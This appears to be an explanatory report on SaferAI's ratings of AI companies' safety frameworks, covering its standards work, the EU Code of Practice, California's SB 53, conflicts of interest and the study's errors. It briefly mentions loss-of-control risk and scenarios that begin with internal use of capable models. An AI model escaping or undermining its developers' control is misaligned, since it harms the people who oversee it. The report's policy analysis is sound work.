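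The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) grades safety frameworks separately. Google DeepMind received a C- overall and Meta a D, but both received a D+ for their frameworks, as did xAI. The disagreement with SaferAI therefore mostly disappears when only frameworks are compared. The institute drew on SaferAI's criteria, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

The institute relies on a panel of experts, who can consider research, news reports and information that companies supply privately. This partly answers Google DeepMind's complaint about scope, but the panel has more information about some companies than others. Fortune (2025) reported that only five of the eight companies in the winter edition had answered the institute's survey. SaferAI considers less material, but it reviews the same kind of document for every company.

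Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that companies' safety practices persistently fell short of their published frameworks. This is a serious problem for any rating that takes frameworks at face value, and it weakens the defence that companies do more than they write down.

The Future of Life Institute reported that by summer 2026, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth place in the index and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh, with a failing grade. Mistral came last. SaferAI's table has no information about Mistral because the company had published no framework for SaferAI to score.

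Outside evaluators who test models directly can find things that a company's framework leaves out. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with such evaluators, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the science of evaluation and the evaluators' independence. A company can decide which evaluators get access, so they may hesitate to offend it. SaferAI scores published frameworks, so a company cannot prevent a rating by withholding access.

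## Standards, the EU Code of Practice and rating work as a career

SaferAI also works on European and international technical standards for AI, helped design a reporting scheme for the G7 governments, and gave feedback on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. Of these, the Code matters most for the ratings because it gives legal weight to the kind of document SaferAI scores.

### SaferAI's part in the rules

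A technical standard turns a broad legal duty into steps a company can follow and an auditor can check. The standards that support the EU's AI Act come from JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. SaferAI claims on its recruitment page to have made "significant contributions" to standards work on risk management for large language models.

Other organisations confirm SaferAI's roles in standards work, but not how much those roles matter. AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy* names SaferAI's head of standards as co-leader of JTC 21's project on AI risk management and editor of an international standard on benchmarking and red-teaming language models. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* adds that he leads an early-stage project on the safety of AI models. Speakers usually supply such profiles themselves, so a report from another participant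 is useful. The European trade union confederation ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) records that SaferAI's representatives attended JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen that November as members of national delegations. About 200 people from 22 European countries had registered. SaferAI clearly takes part, but people outside the committee cannot easily tell which clauses it changed.

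The project began in April 2024 and produced a public draft in June 2026, according to *AI Risk Management*, a project page from DIN, the German standards institute. The draft requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. Campos and colleagues had wanted regulators to set a limit, as they do in aviation.

The standard also has a different scope from the ratings. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, the standard supports the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, including those used in the workplace. It would apply to a tool that sorts job applications, while the Code would apply to the safety framework of the company whose model powers the tool.

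OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists SaferAI in the task force that informed the design of the G7's reporting scheme, alongside Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Organisations that join the scheme answer structured questions about how they carry out the 11 actions in the G7's code of conduct. The first round opened in February 2025 and produced 25 reports. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes a second version meant to attract a wider range of organisations. Joining is voluntary and the companies describe their own practices, so the scheme gives outside assessors more material but doesn't replace their assessment.

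SaferAI's influence on the Code of Practice is harder to trace. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names three chairs and six vice-chairs for its safety and security chapter, none of whom is an author of SaferAI's ratings study. Papadatos gave feedback through a public process that took input from more than 1,400 stakeholders. SaferAI says that an earlier workshop it held in Brussels with Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, helped build a coalition for including civil society in the drafting.

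In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk given a month after the Code appeared, Campos (2025) said that the Code had "largely improved upon" SaferAI's risk management framework. This suggests that he sees the Code as a successor to SaferAI's work, though he did not claim to have written any of the Code. Stelling and colleagues also note that their criteria resemble some of the Code's provisions. The resemblance could have arisen without direct influence, since both sets of writers could draw on the same risk management literature and company policies.

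SaferAI has close ties to some of the people who led the drafting of the Code. Marta Ziosi, one of the vice-chairs, wrote a memo with Gealy, Campos and others three months after the Code was published. The memo, *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), compared company frameworks with formal standards. Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs, had endorsed SaferAI's first ratings. The field is small enough that the same people often write the rules, assess the companies and recommend each other's work.

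### The Code and SaferAI's criteria

Papadatos explained the Code's requirements in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The safety chapter applies to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, which included every frontier model at the time. A company must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, estimate the risk from its model, and add safeguards until the risk is within that limit. It describes this process in a framework and explains in a separate report how it applied the process to each model.

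The Code and SaferAI's criteria cover much of the same ground:

| Subject | SaferAI's criteria | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Marks for covering known dangers and justifying any omissions | Four by default: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| Risk modelling | Marks for publishing the models, defining the method and having outsiders validate the result | Companies must model how each risk could lead to harm |
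| Size of the risk | Separate marks for a tolerance in words, with probabilities, and fully in numbers | Companies must estimate probability and severity, in numbers or in words |
| Thresholds | Paired thresholds for capabilities and safeguards | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, and a security goal naming the attackers to keep out |
| Outside evaluation | More marks for firmer promises | Independent evaluators must test models as well as the company's own staff |
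| Incidents | Marks for promising to share information with authorities | Companies must make a first report within 2 to 15 days |

The Code and SaferAI's ratings differ mainly over the use of numbers. Suppose a company described perfectly in words the most harm it would accept from every risk, but gave no probabilities. It would satisfy only one of SaferAI's three equally weighted criteria for defining a risk tolerance. These criteria make up 80% of the marks for setting a tolerance, so the company would score about 27% there, assuming it had no formal process for choosing its limits. That would still beat all twelve rated companies, the highest of which is Meta with 22%. A company could therefore estimate its risks in a way that the Code allows and still score badly with SaferAI.

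The Code is more prescriptive than SaferAI about which dangers a company should address, because it starts from a fixed list of four, whereas SaferAI lets a company earn marks by justifying an omission. Papadatos wrote in July 2025 that no company's framework dealt with all four comprehensively. Anthropic's left out manipulation, for example, and Meta's left out loss of control. Stelling and colleagues later found that only Google DeepMind covered all four.

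Papadatos also saw gaps in the Code. Companies still choose their own level of acceptable risk. The Code also leaves out models that a company uses only internally, because the AI Act regulates models placed on the European market. A developer might use its most capable model for months to do AI research before releasing it, and some of the worst loss-of-control scenarios begin with this kind of internal use.

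### How frameworks acquired legal weight

California's SB 53 does cover internal use. Stelling and colleagues explain that large developers must publish a framework for managing risk, including risk from models they use internally, and face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. What counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

The law makes a framework's wording more important, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. If xAI failed to alert law enforcement to a threat, it would have broken the promise in its draft framework but probably not the weaker one in its final version. A company lawyer worried about fines might therefore recommend wording that SaferAI marks down. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed promises may expose a company to liability, but reply that frameworks are supposed to make companies accountable.

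The Code reduces this problem because a company that signs it must include certain things in its framework. However, signing is voluntary and offers less legal protection than Papadatos suggested. He wrote that a company following the Code would gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would assume it complied with the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this presumption as an advantage that harmonised standards, the formal European standards JTC 21 is writing, have over codes of practice. A company can use the Code to help show that it complies, but regulators do not have to assume that it does.

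European fines can be much larger than Californian ones. The maximum is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million. Papadatos doubted that such fines would deter companies already spending far more than they earned, and thought the Code's success would depend on how much political will and money the Commission put into enforcement. In summer 2025, the US government was pushing back against the Code, and 46 chief executives had asked for a two-year pause in the rules.

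The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This extension matters less each month because companies replace their leading models quickly.

In 2024 Campos justified the ratings as a substitute for assessments that governments were not making. The Code partly fills that gap. Companies that sign it must submit their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, which also receives the reports on individual models. The Office can therefore compare what a company promised with what it did, which SaferAI cannot do in its ratings. But companies only have to publish summaries of these frameworks and reports, and the public cannot check an official assessment that is not published. Published ratings will remain useful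 unless the AI Office explains its judgements in similar detail.

Legal compliance may also make frameworks look more alike without making them adequate. METR (2025) released a free template, drawn mainly from the Code and partly from SB 53, with example wording and blanks for a company to fill in. METR warned that it did not believe the template was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. The Future of Life Institute concluded that the leading companies' newer frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes left unclear who had authority to decide.

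### Advising, rating and raising money

SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which it then ranked third of twelve. Stelling and colleagues disclose in two footnotes that SaferAI "contributed to the process". Campos went further in his 2025 talk, saying "we co-wrote" the framework. A reader cannot tell from the footnotes how much of the text SaferAI wrote or whether G42 paid for the help.

G42's scores hardly suggest favouritism, since they are low for risk identification and risk analysis, where SaferAI has done much of its own research. But G42 has some of the highest marks in governance, including 90% each for outside compliance reviews and for sharing information with other companies and governments. SaferAI may have persuaded G42 to make good promises, or it may have known which phrases would earn marks, and the text would be the same either way.

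There are good reasons to let people who advise AI companies also work on ratings and standards. Advisers learn which precautions a company finds difficult and why, which can help them write more realistic criteria. Advice can also improve a company's framework directly, while a low score may not lead to any change. Few people know both risk management and frontier AI, so barring advisers from this work would exclude much of the available expertise. It would also leave more of the rule-writing to the companies, which already have many more seats than nonprofits in groups such as the G7 task force.

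A rating organisation that advises the companies it rates has a conflict of interest familiar from accounting. After the Enron scandal, the United States barred audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, because a firm that wants to keep a client has a reason to go easy on it. Companies may also buy a rating organisation's advice in the hope of a better score. Bengio had objected to companies grading their own homework, and SaferAI's rating of G42 raised a similar problem because SaferAI had helped to write the material it rated.

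SaferAI could reduce the conflict fairly cheaply by having an outside researcher score G42 and any future client. Anyone can already do this using the quotations and reasons SaferAI publishes, but so far it depends on a reader choosing to.

Donors can create a conflict of interest too. SaferAI's main funders in 2024 were Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs promise to give away part of their wealth, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first major funding round, in 2021, and Anthropic has come first in each set of SaferAI's ratings. This is not evidence that the money affected the scores, but Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is so narrow that readers have reason to want the connection disclosed beside the ranking.

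SaferAI still depended on grants in late 2025. *Chief Operating Officer* (2025), a SaferAI job advertisement, listed fundraising first among the duties, which included managing donor relationships, writing grant proposals and forecasting how long the money would last. A grant-funded organisation does not need to sell to the companies it rates, which helps its independence, but its staff have less job security.

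### The work and the people who do it

For the twelve-company study, one researcher gave the initial scores for risk identification, analysis and treatment, and another did so for governance. Two more then reviewed every score to check that the reasons were sound and that similar wording had earned similar scores at different companies. Together they read over 100 pages of company policy and wrote more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions, about 130 for each of the 780 scores. When a company changed its framework partway through, they rescored the affected criteria and rechecked the other companies.

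Most rating work is slow, comparative reading. A researcher has to notice when one company says it "will" do something that another says it "may" do, remember how a third worded it, and explain the difference in terms the companies could accept. Knowledge of AI helps with the criteria on capabilities and safeguards, and knowledge of auditing or corporate governance helps with the rest.

The study also contains errors, which are easy to miss in a document of this size. The peer ceiling is 54% in the summary but 51% in the discussion and conclusion. The lower figure is the average of 47, 28, 54 and 75, which uses OpenAI's 28% score for risk analysis instead of the 39% ceiling. The number of companies scoring zero on the search for unknown risks is also inconsistent, with eight in the discussion and nine in the detailed table. The researchers apparently corrected some scores but missed places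 where they had used the old ones.

The references are worse, and still included the misplaced Nigerian study of contraceptive knowledge in April 2026. Stelling and colleagues cite a paper on optimisation methods for control systems to support the claim that AI can improve unpredictably, and a study of how drivers adjust their speed in fog to support the claim that older industries learned from accidents. They also list one forum post about Anthropic's policy twice, crediting it to Buck Shlegeris in one entry and Holden Karnofsky in the other.

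None of this changes a company's score, but it damages trust in the study. Anyone doing similar work should check their references as carefully as SaferAI assigns its scores, by opening each source and finding the passage that supports the claim.

People come to this work from different careers. Gealy spent fifteen years in the American and European space industries, where he trained satellite operators and worked on the testing and launch of spacecraft that resupplied the International Space Station, according to OECD's *James Gealy*. Murray previously worked in corporate risk management, and Campos ran courses on AI. An engineer or auditor who knows how another industry controls danger may need to learn about AI, but has experience that many AI researchers lack.

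SaferAI has advertised jobs in research, standards and policy. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, a jobs site for people who want to work on major global problems, listed a research post in Paris, London or San Francisco that involved testing frontier models and improving methods of risk management. It also listed a post for a standards researcher, who would draft documents for international bodies and argue over their wording in committee. Effective Altruism described the pay only as competitive, with health and retirement benefits. Applicants for SaferAI's *Head of Policy* post needed policy experience and fluent French and English.

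SaferAI's *Research Scientist* advertisement was for a post modelling the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Applicants would have a screening call, a paid test with a follow-up interview, and a three-day paid trial with the team. SaferAI encouraged people to apply even if they lacked some of the listed skills.

Few jobs are devoted entirely to rating companies, so most people will need to look more widely. METR and the Future of Life Institute also assess AI developers, and regulators need people who can read a framework critically. CeSIA, another AI safety organisation in Paris, advertised three posts in its *How to prevent AI's 2008 moment*, with a deadline in May 2026. The posts included head of policy analysis, which did not require French, and head of communications.

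Experience rating companies can also lead to broader work. Murray helped write the International AI Safety Report 2026, a large scientific review led by Bengio. Stelling, the ratings study's first author, has since left SaferAI.

In October 2026 Bengio urged staff who prioritise safety to leave frontier AI companies. Some of them would be valuable to a rating organisation, because they have seen how a company makes decisions that its framework describes in only a sentence. Some might still own shares in a former employer, and they should not score it or its competitors.
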